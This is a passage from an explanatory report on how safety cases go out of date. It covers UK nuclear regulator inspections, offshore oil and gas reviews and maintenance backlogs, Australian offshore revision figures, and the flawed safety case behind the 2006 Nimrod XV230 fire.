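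Plants must test their protection equipment regularly, so operators should notice this kind of wear. But an owner that wants to replace the equipment has to persuade the NRC that the new system is safe, while an owner that keeps it doesn't have to show that the old system is still the better choice. Long reviews make this imbalance worse. They also encourage owners to save up changes for one large project, much as software teams do when every release takes a fixed amount of work. A large project has more connections for engineers and reviewers to check.

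Limerick's owner will face a smaller version of the same choice whenever it wants to correct the new software, even if 50.59 allows the correction without another amendment. If each correction takes months to justify, engineers may leave minor faults in place and write instructions for working around them. The time these corrections take would be a better guide to the work of upkeep than the three years of the original review.

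## What inspectors find in safety cases at UK nuclear sites

The NRC's licensing files show how a regulator handles one large change. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also inspects the routines operators use to keep their safety cases up to date between large changes, and publishes summaries of these inspections. The summaries mostly describe weaknesses in the procedures, guidance and staffing that should keep safety cases current, and rarely describe a particular safety case that had gone out of date.

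### The conditions on a site licence

ONR attaches the same numbered conditions to every nuclear site licence. Most of them don't prescribe a method. The licensee must "make and implement adequate arrangements", and inspectors judge both the arrangements and how well the licensee carries them out, as ONR (2026) explains in a report on the Sizewell B power station.

The table lists the main conditions that affect the upkeep of a safety case, with an illustration from the tank and pump example.

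| Condition | What the licensee must do | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| LC14, safety documentation | Have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases | Write the argument about the pump, valve and alarm, and check it |
| LC15, periodic review | Review and reassess safety cases systematically at intervals | Every ten years or so, compare the whole argument with the tank as it is now |
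| LC22, modifications | Control changes that may affect safety, and classify them by safety significance | Grade the new pump before fitting it |
| LC23, operating rules | Identify in the safety case the limits for safe operation, and stay within them | Never pump in more than 100 litres a minute |
| LC24, operating instructions | Give staff written instructions for work that may affect safety | Tell operators to stop the pump within ten minutes of the alarm |

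LC22 covers changes that someone proposes. LC15 covers everything else, such as gradual wear, new knowledge about hazards, and errors that have been in the safety case since the plant opened. LC23 makes the safety case binding in daily work, because an operator who exceeds a limit in the safety case also breaks a condition of the licence. Inspectors checked LC23 at a nuclear weapons site in October 2023 and rated it Green, the best rating, along with six other conditions (ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026)).

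### Ratings and attention levels

A Green rating means ONR will take no formal action, because the licensee generally follows what ONR calls relevant good practice or has only minor shortfalls. Amber means ONR will seek improvement, and Red means ONR will demand it. Inspectors can also record a shortfall as a "regulatory issue", which they track until the licensee deals with it. These issues range from Level 1, the most serious, to Level 4.

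ONR also gives each site one of three levels of regulatory attention, described in its *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025). Most sites get routine attention. Sites get enhanced attention when their performance or technical problems require more work from the regulator. Significantly enhanced attention can mean that a company has fundamental shortcomings, but ONR also uses it where the hazard is very large or where it wants faster progress, as with the old waste stores at Sellafield.

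One of the supporting indicators that help ONR set these levels is "Nuclear safety case adequacy and currency". Adequacy means the argument is good enough, and currency means it is up to date. Because the indicator covers both, a bad result doesn't show which is at fault. A badly argued safety case for a new building could worsen the result even if it was up to date.

### Sellafield's new processes and old guidance

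Sellafield, in Cumbria, stores and treats nuclear waste, some of it in decades-old ponds and silos. From 17 to 19 November 2021, ONR inspected how the site's operator, Sellafield Ltd, produces safety cases under LC14. The inspectors found shortfalls in addition to those the company had already identified. In response, Sellafield Ltd drew up a multi-year improvement plan covering its processes for producing safety cases, the guidance for the engineers who write them, its internal checks, its supply of qualified staff, and a safety case for the site as a whole.

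By September 2023, ONR had raised Sellafield's attention level for safety case adequacy and currency to Enhanced because of "an adverse trend of assessment findings", according to *Sellafield*, its summary of an inspection that month. This means ONR's specialists had been finding more or worse problems in the safety cases they assessed. The summary doesn't give the number of findings or how many concerned out-of-date material. ONR was also pursuing the company over shortfalls in how it recorded and re-evaluated important safety decisions for one of the waste silos. Such shortfalls lead to out-of-date safety arguments, because engineers who don't know the reason for a decision can't tell when it stops being valid.

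The September inspection tested whether the revised processes worked in practice. An inspector who specialised in fault studies, the analysis of what can go wrong in a plant, chose a safety case that Sellafield Ltd was still developing. The inspector went through the process with the people responsible and compared its main steps with their records.

The safety case concerned moving highly radioactive liquid from old tanks to newer ones. Leaving the liquid in the old tanks was risky because they were deteriorating. Moving it could cause an overflow or an airborne release, and the ventilation duct on the old side was deteriorating too. The site could also end up with waste it couldn't dispose of. Sellafield Ltd argued that a timely transfer, using existing equipment and extra precautions, struck the best balance between these risks. An argument like this can go out of date even if nobody modifies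 the plant, because if the transfer slips by several years, the old tanks will be in worse condition than Sellafield Ltd assumed when it compared the risks.

The inspector concluded that the company had shown its revised process worked in this case, and rated the inspection Green. The inspection was a fair test of the new process, but it provides little evidence about the safety cases that Sellafield's engineers had written under the old one.

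ONR returned in March 2024 to check on the improvement plan. Sellafield Ltd had almost finished revising its processes. Each process document now had a running "Index of Change", which staff reviewed periodically to decide when the document needed an update. The guidance was in a much worse state. The company had found that many of the documents were old and that nobody had reviewed them, according to ONR's March summary, also titled *Sellafield*. This concerned the inspectors, as did the uncertainty over whether and how engineers used the guidance when writing safety cases.

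Updating the processes had created another problem. The inspectors said the "line of sight" between the new process documents and the old guidance had largely been lost, which made the guidance less useful for putting the processes into practice. Kelly and McDermid described the same ripple effect in safety cases, but here it affected the documents that engineers consult to write them.

ONR still rated the inspection Green and raised a single Level 4 issue, explaining that Sellafield Ltd had found most of the guidance problems itself and had already delivered much of its plan. Because a full review of the guidance would take several years, ONR said it would close the issue once the company had designed a new set of guidance, planned the transition and produced a few of the documents. This is a practical way to supervise a long job, but it means the issue can be closed before all the guidance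 is up to date.

Some of the delay came from Sellafield Ltd's shortage of staff in several specialist areas, particularly radiological safety. Inspectors advised the company to consider bringing in contractors so that other priorities wouldn't hold up the guidance. Work on the safety case for the whole site had not begun, which ONR accepted because the guidance and staffing had to improve first. More than two years after the November 2021 inspection, the company had renewed its procedures but still had years of work left on the documents that explain how to follow them.

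### Grading a modification

Under the US rule 50.59, engineers decide whether a change needs the regulator's approval. Under LC22, they grade the change by its safety significance, and a higher grade brings more scrutiny. ONR may also set a "hold point", where work must stop until ONR gives permission. When deciding whether one is necessary, ONR considers how reliably the company grades its changes. If an engineer grades a change too low, it may therefore miss the checks that would have exposed the mistake.

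ONR's *Sellafield Site* lists six gaps that ONR found when it inspected Sellafield's grading system in May 2023. One concerned how the company classified changes that contribute only indirectly to nuclear safety, and another concerned which proposals it sent to its nuclear safety committee. A third concerned its use of "mitigated consequences", meaning the harm that could still occur if the protective equipment works.

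ONR's summary gives only a heading for this last gap, but the tank example shows how such a method could go wrong. Suppose an engineer grades the change to a pump that delivers 130 litres a minute, assuming that the relief valve will protect the tank. The worst outcome then seems to be a harmless discharge through the valve, so the change gets a low grade. But the valve can pass only 100 litres a minute, so the new pump will overwhelm the protection that the grade depends on.

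The inspectors judged that none of the six gaps was significant, raised three Level 4 issues and gave a Green rating. But they said Sellafield would have to improve its grading, particularly on two of these issues, before ONR could give it more weight when deciding on hold points. The summary doesn't identify any modification that engineers had graded wrongly, so it is evidence of a weak method but not of the number of errors.

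Inspectors also gave a Green rating when they sampled the control of modifications at a plutonium facility in September 2025, according to ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2025).

### Periodic reviews at Aldermaston and Sizewell B

A periodic review is the most direct test of whether a safety case is current, because engineers have to compare the document with the plant even if nobody has reported a change.

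In January 2026, ONR inspected the third periodic review of a facility at Aldermaston, where the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) works on Britain's nuclear warheads. According to the summary, also titled ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026), the inspectors wanted to know whether AWE had established four things:

- how far the facility and its safety case conformed to current good practice in the industry;
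- how far the safety documents were still valid and matched the plant as it is now;
- whether the equipment and arrangements would keep the facility safe until the next review or the end of its life;
- what safety improvements the facility needed.

The inspectors read the review's findings, questioned the people who had carried it out and walked through the facility to see how staff did tasks important to safety. They judged the review adequate and rated it Green. They mainly criticised AWE for not doing "human factors walkdowns", in which specialists go to the workplace to see how people do their tasks. Under international guidance, periodic reviews should include these visits. Without them, a review could miss habits like the early refuelling at Millstone. ONR found no nuclear safety deficiencies linked to this gap during its own walkdown, so it raised only a Level 4 issue.

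ONR scheduled one day for this inspection, whereas outside engineers spent 160,000 hours checking Millstone Unit 3 against its safety documents. In a day, inspectors can judge whether a company reviewed its safety case sensibly, but they have to rely on the company's work for most of the checking of the plant against it.

Sizewell B, in Suffolk, is the UK's only pressurised water reactor. Its owner, EDF, wants to run it until at least 2055, 20 years longer than originally planned. In its October 2025 annual report, ONR judged part of EDF's periodic review inadequate. This part was the systematic review of hazards and of "deterministic" safety cases, which assume that a particular fault occurs and show that the plant can cope with it. ONR also said that EDF took too long to resolve the shortfalls that the periodic review had found.

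ONR said none of this was serious enough to stop the reactor, and it agreed with EDF what work was needed. Sizewell B stayed at routine attention for safety, so routine attention doesn't guarantee that a site's periodic review was adequate.

The matter was still open a year later. In the Chief Nuclear Inspector's report of 8 October 2026, ONR gave "the need for periodic safety review improvements at Sizewell B" as one of several reasons the industry needed "stronger and more sustained delivery" (nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026)).

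ONR's criticism means that one of the main ways of finding errors in Sizewell B's safety case was not working as it should, though it doesn't prove that the safety case is wrong. If nobody finds an old error in a periodic review, it may stay in the document until the next review. Slow repairs are a different problem, because the company already knows about the shortfall but continues to operate with it.

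ONR has also looked for safety cases that might go out of date because the environment is changing. In 2023–24, it asked 14 companies responsible for 32 sites to assess how well prepared they were for climate change, then inspected five sites between June and October 2024. One aim was to check whether companies had considered recent climate projections in the relevant safety cases. ONR found no fundamental problem with the sites' current safety, but concluded that companies still had work to do to protect them against the medium- and long-term effects of climate change.

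### Instructions at Barrow

An accurate safety case may still fail to protect people if those who run the equipment don't know its claims. In the tank example, the argument depends on operators stopping the pump within ten minutes of the alarm. If the instructions by the control panel don't include this limit, the operators may not know about it.

In May 2026, ONR inspected how BAE Systems Marine, which builds the Royal Navy's submarines at Barrow, turned the claims in its safety cases into written instructions. Inspectors found that the people who wrote, reviewed and authorised the instructions had inadequate guidance, training and support, and that some instructions were inconsistent or hard to use. The more significant weaknesses were in the groups responsible for operations, docking and authorising nuclear services. Another part of the business did better.

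ONR linked these weaknesses to shortfalls in recent readiness inspections and to "recent safety case breaches". It rated the inspection Amber and raised a Level 3 issue, according to ONR's *Devonshire Dock Complex (Barrow)*. The summary doesn't describe the breaches, so readers can't tell how dangerous they were or how much the instructions contributed.

At both Sellafield and BAE Systems Marine, the licensee or its internal assurance team had already recognised the problem. Sellafield Ltd had a record of delivering its plan, which ONR gave as a reason for the Green rating. BAE Systems Marine had an improvement plan, but could not show that it was mature or had the people and money it needed, and similar efforts had failed before. ONR cited this when it raised the Level 3 issue. The ratings therefore partly reflect how much ONR trusts a company to fix a problem, as well as how serious the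 problem is.

### Why Hartlepool is under closer scrutiny

A site's attention level can reflect problems other than its safety cases, as it does at Hartlepool, another EDF power station. ONR moved Hartlepool to enhanced attention for safety partly because of concerns about "the production of adequate nuclear safety cases", but also because of workers' health and safety and the number of incidents on site. On 24 March 2026, ONR raised the level again, to significantly enhanced attention, citing "targeted engagements" that had identified areas for improvement (Dalton (2026), in *UK Regulator Places Hartlepool Nuclear Station Under Extra Scrutiny*).

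The published evidence points more towards accidents at work than towards a decline in the station's safety cases. In the October 2026 report, ONR described a steady increase in events at the site and said that they primarily concerned site health and safety, not nuclear safety, though some workers were harmed. EDF reported 36 incidents between January 2025 and May 2026, 35 of them officially rated "without safety significance" (Pashby, 2026, *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*). ONR continued to judge the station safe to operate.

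In 2025, ONR reported that Hartlepool and its sister station, Heysham 1, faced a higher risk because their boilers lacked a diverse water supply. EDF was considering other sources of water and preparing an updated safety case. In December 2024, it had extended the planned lives of both stations by a year, to March 2027. ONR had told EDF that running its older reactors for longer would require "significant investment in safety case development". Keeping a safety case current can therefore become more expensive as a plant nears closure, when its owner has the least time to recover the cost.

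### Why these inspections don't give a rate

Of the seven inspections above for which ONR published a rating, six were Green and one was Amber. These ratings do not show what share of sites have a problem or what share have current safety cases.

ONR doesn't choose its inspections at random. It returned to Sellafield, for example, because of earlier findings and the raised attention level. Such choices should make problems more common among the inspections than across the industry. Other factors could make the results look better than normal practice. Companies know in advance that inspectors are coming, and at Sellafield in March 2024 inspectors praised the company's preparation. A Green rating also allows for minor shortfalls, and it usually applies to the arrangements for managing safety cases, not to every document produced under them.

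The inspections are better evidence of what can go wrong under a regulator that checks for it. They show that a company can renew its processes without updating its guidance, carry out a periodic review that the regulator finds partly inadequate, or fail to turn the claims in its safety case into usable instructions. The Sellafield records also show how long repairs can take.

To estimate how often UK nuclear safety cases are out of date, ONR would have to compare a random sample of them with the plants they describe. Outside reviewers did something similar with Millstone's 50.59 decisions.

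### The complaint that safety cases are too long

While inspectors were asking companies to improve their safety cases, the government was hearing that the documents had become excessive. In 2025, the Prime Minister asked John Fingleton to lead an independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which was to find ways of regulating that would help the industry build and operate without compromising safety. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) attributes high costs to three features of regulation and makes 47 recommendations.

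The Taskforce's central finding was that the regulatory system involved more process than the risks justified. According to an ONR article reprinted in nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), safety cases "had grown in volume and complexity", regulators sometimes duplicated each other's work, and everyone had become too cautious. The UK government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. Its *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* repeats the finding that the system was "overly complex" and "bureaucratic", and says the government expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027.

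The Taskforce's criticism is compatible with what inspectors found, because a longer safety case gives engineers more to check after each change. Sellafield's old guidance may be an example, since the company would have had less to review if it had fewer documents. Excessive paperwork can also delay improvements to the plant, a complaint the US industry made about digital control systems.

But a shorter safety case is easier to maintain only if the right parts are removed. A team could safely delete repeated descriptions of the tank, but if it also deleted the sentence saying that operators have ten minutes to respond to the alarm, the next engineer to replace the pump might not realise that the limit existed. Shortening safety cases could therefore add to the unrecorded assumptions that Kelly and McDermid blamed for stale safety cases. The Taskforce was also mainly concerned with delivering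 nuclear projects, and a document that is too long for approving a new reactor might still contain information that engineers will need 30 years later.

ONR has largely accepted the criticism. In September 2026, it and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or planned to change to speed up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). The government as a whole has moved more slowly. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026).

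ONR has also published a policy on how inspectors should use relevant good practice, the benchmark behind their ratings. ONR emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law doesn't prescribe. It says the policy supports efficient regulation without lowering safety standards.

A larger revision is due in December 2026, when ONR expects to publish new versions of the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases (nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026)). If the new principles change what inspectors count as a shortfall, ratings from before and after the revision won't be directly comparable. A drop in findings could mean that companies were maintaining their safety cases better or that inspectors were requiring less.

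## What reviews and inspections find offshore

At nuclear sites, ONR's inspectors mostly examine how companies manage their safety cases. Offshore, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has also sent teams to check the condition of the equipment the safety cases rely on.

UK oil and gas installations have safety cases because of the fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator or owner of every installation write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The first regulations followed in 1992. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) reminded the industry that Cullen saw the safety case as an aid to thinking and not an end in itself.

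### When operators must revise

The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, require an operator to revise its safety case "when appropriate", which always includes a "material change" to the installation. The operator must normally send the regulator the revised text at least three months in advance, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Moving a production platform to a new location is a material change, but work on a well never is. Most other cases are a matter of judgement, and the industry's trade association, OEUK, publishes advice on them in *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*.

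At least every five years, the operator must also carry out a "thorough review" of the whole safety case and send the regulator a summary. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* suggests including staff who neither run the installation nor maintain its safety case. An accepted material change doesn't restart the five-year period, because HSE assesses only the parts of the safety case that cover the change. The thorough review is therefore the only scheduled time anyone has to reconsider the whole argument, much like a periodic review at a nuclear site. HSE can order one sooner, for example if it suspects that the safety case "may not reflect the true situation on the installation".

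The three-month wait gives operators a reason to decide that a change isn't material. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), an evidence review for HSE, reports one operator's complaint that the wait prevents quick decisions. One complaint is weak evidence, but the procedure clearly doesn't suit a temporary repair that will be in place for only six weeks.

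### Rewriting 320 safety cases

Burger also reports the cost of updating safety cases across a whole industry. Between July 2015 and July 2018, companies moved 320 installations from the 2005 regulations to the 2015 ones. This cost them about £43 million (roughly £134,000 per installation), plus £2.6 million (roughly £8,000 per installation) in charges for the regulator's assessments. HSE had expected the companies' costs to be higher, at about £171,000 for each of 386 installations.

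These companies were adapting to new legal requirements, such as a corporate policy on preventing major accidents, and may have spent some of the money on work outside the safety case. The figures therefore give a rough idea of what a full revision can cost, but they don't show the cost of updating a safety case when equipment changes.

Twenty of the 21 operators' representatives who answered the question agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident hazards. They weren't asked whether their own safety cases matched their installations. In workshops and interviews, operators complained that safety cases had grown, some to more than 1,000 pages, and that their length discouraged workers from reading them. One safety representative called the safety case "almost impenetrable" for workers. Workers who use the equipment every day are well placed to notice when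 a description of it is wrong, but only if they have read that description.

### Worn equipment and sound descriptions

HSE's Key Programme 3 (KP3) examined asset integrity from 2004 to 2007. HSE's *Key programme final reports* defines asset integrity as the ability of equipment to do its job effectively while protecting people and the environment. Teams of three inspectors, two of them specialists, scored each topic on a standard list as red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or green for compliance (HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*).

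The teams visited nearly 100 installations, about 40 percent of the UK total, and found the infrastructure in poor condition on more than half of them, according to slides published by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2025). Offshore Technology, a trade website, reports that nearly 60 percent fell short. Even if every installation that HSE didn't visit was in good condition, more than a fifth of all UK installations had poor infrastructure. Few of the sources on other industries have enough data for a minimum estimate like this.

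The estimate is for poor equipment, not stale safety cases. But a platform's safety case depends on claims that valves will close, fire pumps will start and steel will bear its load. Wear can make these claims false, as with the ageing analogue circuits at US nuclear plants.

Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* reports that companies across the industry poorly understood how worn equipment not classed as safety-critical could affect the control of a major accident. A blocked drain, for instance, might let burning liquid spread to a part of the platform that the safety case treats as protected.

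In July 2008, a government minister asked HSE to review the industry's progress since KP3. Ian Whewell, who headed HSE's offshore division, later warned that maintenance histories had to pass to the new operator when an installation changed hands, the safety magazine SHP reported. Without those records, a company that inherits a safety case can't easily tell whether the claims in it still hold.

HSE then inspected 33 installations from 2011 to 2013 under Key Programme 4 (KP4), which covered ageing equipment. Half of the UK's fixed platforms had reached or passed their design life, according to Energy Voice's *HSE reveal North Sea findings*, though HSE said that older platforms could still operate safely if companies maintained them properly. When a platform passes its design life, someone has to redo any calculation of metal fatigue or corrosion that assumed a shorter life.

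HSE doesn't appear to have published a count from either programme of safety cases that no longer matched their installations. In its more recent guidance on floating installations, HSE (2025) asks operators to consider ageing in their thorough reviews.

### Small changes that add up

When a crew can't do a maintenance task on time, the operator may defer it after assessing whether the installation can safely keep running. The table shows the average backlog of safety-critical maintenance per UK installation, in hours of work, which Offshore Engineer (2016) reported from industry data.

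| | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 500 | 2,200 |
| Corrective maintenance | 750 | 2,700 |
| Deferred maintenance | 700 | 4,000 |
| Total | 1,950 | 8,900 |

Some people in the industry thought the backlog had grown partly because HSE's programmes had led companies to find and list more work. Others thought companies were listing more than they needed to, for fear of getting into trouble for reporting too little. Over roughly the same period, the number of open HSE findings that could have a significant impact fell across all installations, from about 35 in 2008 to 12 in 2014.

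The backlog total doesn't show which items were out of order at the same time. In November 2014, HSE served an enforcement notice on BP solely because of the maintenance backlog at its Bruce facility. Judith Hackitt, HSE's chair, said the operator had "not given any thought to the cumulative impact of this huge backlog" on safety.

The cumulative impact can be much larger than any single assessment suggests. Suppose, for example, that a platform has three independent defences against a gas fire, and the operator accepts a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that all three fail when needed. Temporary changes then weaken all three. Some gas detectors are waiting for parts, the crew has postponed a test of the shutdown valve, and the water spray is running on a backup pump.

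| Defence | Chance of failure in the safety case | Chance of failure after the temporary change |
|---|---|---|
| Gas detectors | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Shutdown valve | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Water spray | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
| All three together | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 |

An engineer who assesses any one of these changes takes the figures for the other two defences from the safety case, and calculates a 1 in 20,000 chance that all three fail, which is acceptable. Three engineers can each do this correctly and together approve changes that make this failure more than 12 times as likely as the operator allows.

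The engineer needs to assess each new deferral against a current list of everything that is out of order. A list of 30 items contains 435 possible pairs, which is a lot to check, so engineers would have to group the items by the hazard they affect. An up-to-date FSAR would have warned the engineers in the Millstone section's cooling example, but updating the safety case would not help here, because operators don't normally rewrite one for a part that is two months late.

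If nobody does this, the combined effect may go unexamined until the next thorough review, which can be almost five years away. By then the crew may have fixed all three defences and deferred other work. The reviewers could find that the safety case matches the platform, even though it was wrong for several months between reviews.

HSE has found weaknesses at several points in this process. KP3 identified problems with how companies assessed deferrals. Energy Voice reported that an inspector found operational risk assessments on the Teekay-operated Foinaven production vessel didn't identify hazards accurately. The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare alarming safety failings in North Sea* describes a TotalEnergies platform where work on pumps critical to a crane was unfinished. The company hadn't assessed why it could keep using the crane or recorded a deferral, so the pumps wouldn't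 have been on the list of deferrals. These findings don't show how often a combination of small changes makes a safety case false, and no public source seems to measure it.

### What enforcement notices cite

There seems to be no press report of an HSE notice since 2020 that cites an operator for failing to revise its safety case. This is only weak evidence that operators revise their safety cases properly, because inspectors may prefer to act on the underlying fault. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's enforcement guidance on the older regulations, says that operating without an accepted safety case is an offence but submitting one late or incomplete is not. If HSE treats the 2015 rules the same way, its notices will more often cite a broken valve or a missed inspection than an outdated safety case.

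The closest example is the Western Isles, a floating production vessel that Dana Petroleum operated about 100 miles east of Shetland. HSE inspectors found that Dana couldn't show that some control room operators were competent to work unsupervised, as its own management documents required. HSE issued an improvement notice, which orders a company to correct a fault by a deadline. According to Energy Voice, the notice said that Dana had failed to comply with its safety case and that this increased the risk.

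As with the early refuelling at Millstone, the safety case described a safer practice than the one staff followed. Dana had to change its practice, because rewriting the safety case to match would have made it accurate but left untested operators in charge of the controls. Audits are one of the main ways a company can find such lapses before an inspector does. In a separate notice, HSE criticised Dana for auditing its safety management too rarely on the Western Isles and on another vessel, the Triton. Dana said it had recognised the need for more audits after pandemic restrictions ended.

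Another notice concerned the Haewene Brim, a production vessel operated by Bluewater. HSE found no evidence that anyone had inspected parts of the mooring system since their installation in 2018, or had assessed how its components might fail (Energy Voice). The moorings may have been sound, but Bluewater couldn't show that they were. The company had shut the vessel down as a precaution before HSE served the notice.

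### Counting revisions in Australia

From 2016 to 2025, operators submitted 752 revised safety cases to Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, or about 75 a year, along with 138 new ones (NOPSEMA's *Annual Data Tables* (2026)). The annual number of revisions ranged from 58 in 2016 to 94 in 2025.

These figures show how much revision takes place, but not how much is needed. One submission can cover several facilities, and some revisions are routine because Australian operators must revise each safety case every five years, even if they have revised it in between. If 150 facilities each had a separate submission, for example, the five-year rule alone would produce 30 revisions a year. NOPSEMA doesn't appear to publish how many changes operators made or how many revisions are overdue.

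NOPSEMA completed 224 assessments of operators' submissions in 2025 and accepted 88 percent of them, according to its *Quarterly Tables 2025*. The total covers several kinds of submission, so the acceptance rate for safety case revisions could be quite different.

More revisions may not mean better upkeep either. Australian Energy Producers, the industry's trade body, objected in its *Offshore Safety Regulations Submission* (2025) that workers' safety representatives could force revisions through the regulator and create unnecessary work. Whether such revisions are unnecessary depends on what the representatives have noticed.

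When the Australian government remade its offshore safety regulations, it also sought to clarify when an operator must revise its safety case. It proposed requiring a revision when a control measure that the safety case identifies as critical to safety is lost or removed. This is more definite than "when appropriate" in the UK rules, but it might not cover the gas fire example, where all three defences are still in place and each is weaker than the safety case assumes.

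## Defence aviation: the Nimrod inquiry

An offshore safety case can be right when the operator writes it and become wrong as the equipment wears. But when BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft, in 2005, much of what they wrote about the danger area was already wrong. They could have described the aircraft as it then was, because the last of the three modifications that together made a catastrophic fire possible had been made some 16 years earlier. One of the aircraft caught fire in flight in 2006.

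### The fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 took off to support coalition forces in southern Afghanistan. About 90 seconds after it took on 22,000 pounds (10 tonnes) of fuel from a tanker aircraft, the crew received a warning of fire in the bomb bay, according to the Defence Secretary's statement in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007). They tried to reach Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded and all 14 people on board died. The crew couldn't get to the part of the fuselage where the fire was, and it had no automatic extinguishers.

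The fire started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near the joint between the starboard wing and the fuselage. A pipe called the cross-feed duct carried very hot air through the bay. When the Ministry of Defence released the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, it said fuel had probably reached the pipe through a gap between two types of insulation.

Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could recover it, so the source of the fuel is less certain. The board thought the fuel was equally likely to have overflowed from a tank during refuelling or leaked from a pipe coupling. In December 2007 the government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes. He had new evidence, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he judged the overflow more likely. The coroner reached a different conclusion, but Haddon-Cave said it didn't fit the evidence.

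If the fuel did overflow, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* points out that the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. In that case, inspecting for worn or broken parts would not have prevented the fire.

### Three modifications in twenty years

The Review identified three design flaws that played a crucial part in the loss.

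| Date | Company | Change | Contribution to the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | Hawker Siddeley | Cross-feed duct | Put a hot pipe near fuel pipes |
| About 1979 | British Aerospace | Extra air-conditioning unit, supplied by the duct | Kept the pipe hot for much more of each flight |
| About 1989 | British Aerospace | Permanent equipment for refuelling in the air | Allowed fuel to overflow just ahead of the bay |

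According to JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, the original duct let crews shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another engine. The 1979 change expanded the duct's role, much as Boeing later expanded the role of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

The effects of such changes can multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose fuel gets into the bay once in 10,000 flying hours, and the duct is hot for 1 percent of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a million hours. An air-conditioning unit that keeps the duct hot for half of each flight raises this to once in 20,000 hours. If the refuelling equipment then makes fuel in the bay ten times as common, they coincide once in 2,000 hours. The risk is now 500 times the original, although an engineer who examined only the air conditioning or only the refuelling equipment might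 have found nothing wrong.

The companies made all three changes without a safety case, because the ministry didn't require one for military aircraft until September 2002. Any other assessment of the changes did not remove the flaw. An anonymous post in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* claims that the aircraft did not meet the military design standard and that the records of its original approval are incomplete. The post is weak evidence, but missing records would help explain why nobody reconsidered the duct when its use changed.

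### How the safety case was made

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the work from 2001. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

The engineers had to identify each hazard, assess how likely and harmful it was, and show what controlled it. A hazard was "open" if work on it was unfinished and "unclassified" if nobody had given it a risk rating. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, according to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A hazard could be in both groups, and the fire hazard from the cross-feed duct, listed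 as H73, was.

The engineers had therefore noticed that the duct could cause a fire, but nobody finished assessing the risk. The Review found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that its work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. For many of these hazards, it had only recommended "further work". The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. BAE Systems later apologised and accepted "full responsibility" for failing to apply its own procedures properly, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

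The ministry's team dealt with the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable" at a meeting in August 2004. He accepted that the grade should have been higher, according to news reports copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

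The safety case put the likelihood of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988. At the claimed rate, that many leaks would have taken 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 Nimrods flying nonstop for a year. Even if the figure was meant for a single coupling, and each aircraft had 100 of them, it would have taken about 34 Nimrods flying nonstop for a year. Anyone who compared the estimate with the maintenance records could have seen that it was badly wrong.

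A more direct warning came in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, when a duct supplying the air-conditioning unit ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review called this a missed "wake up call".

The Review attributed these failures partly to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. A long record without a fire in the bay is some evidence of safety, but this record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the last of the three modifications was only about 15 years old and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had increased the demands on the fleet.

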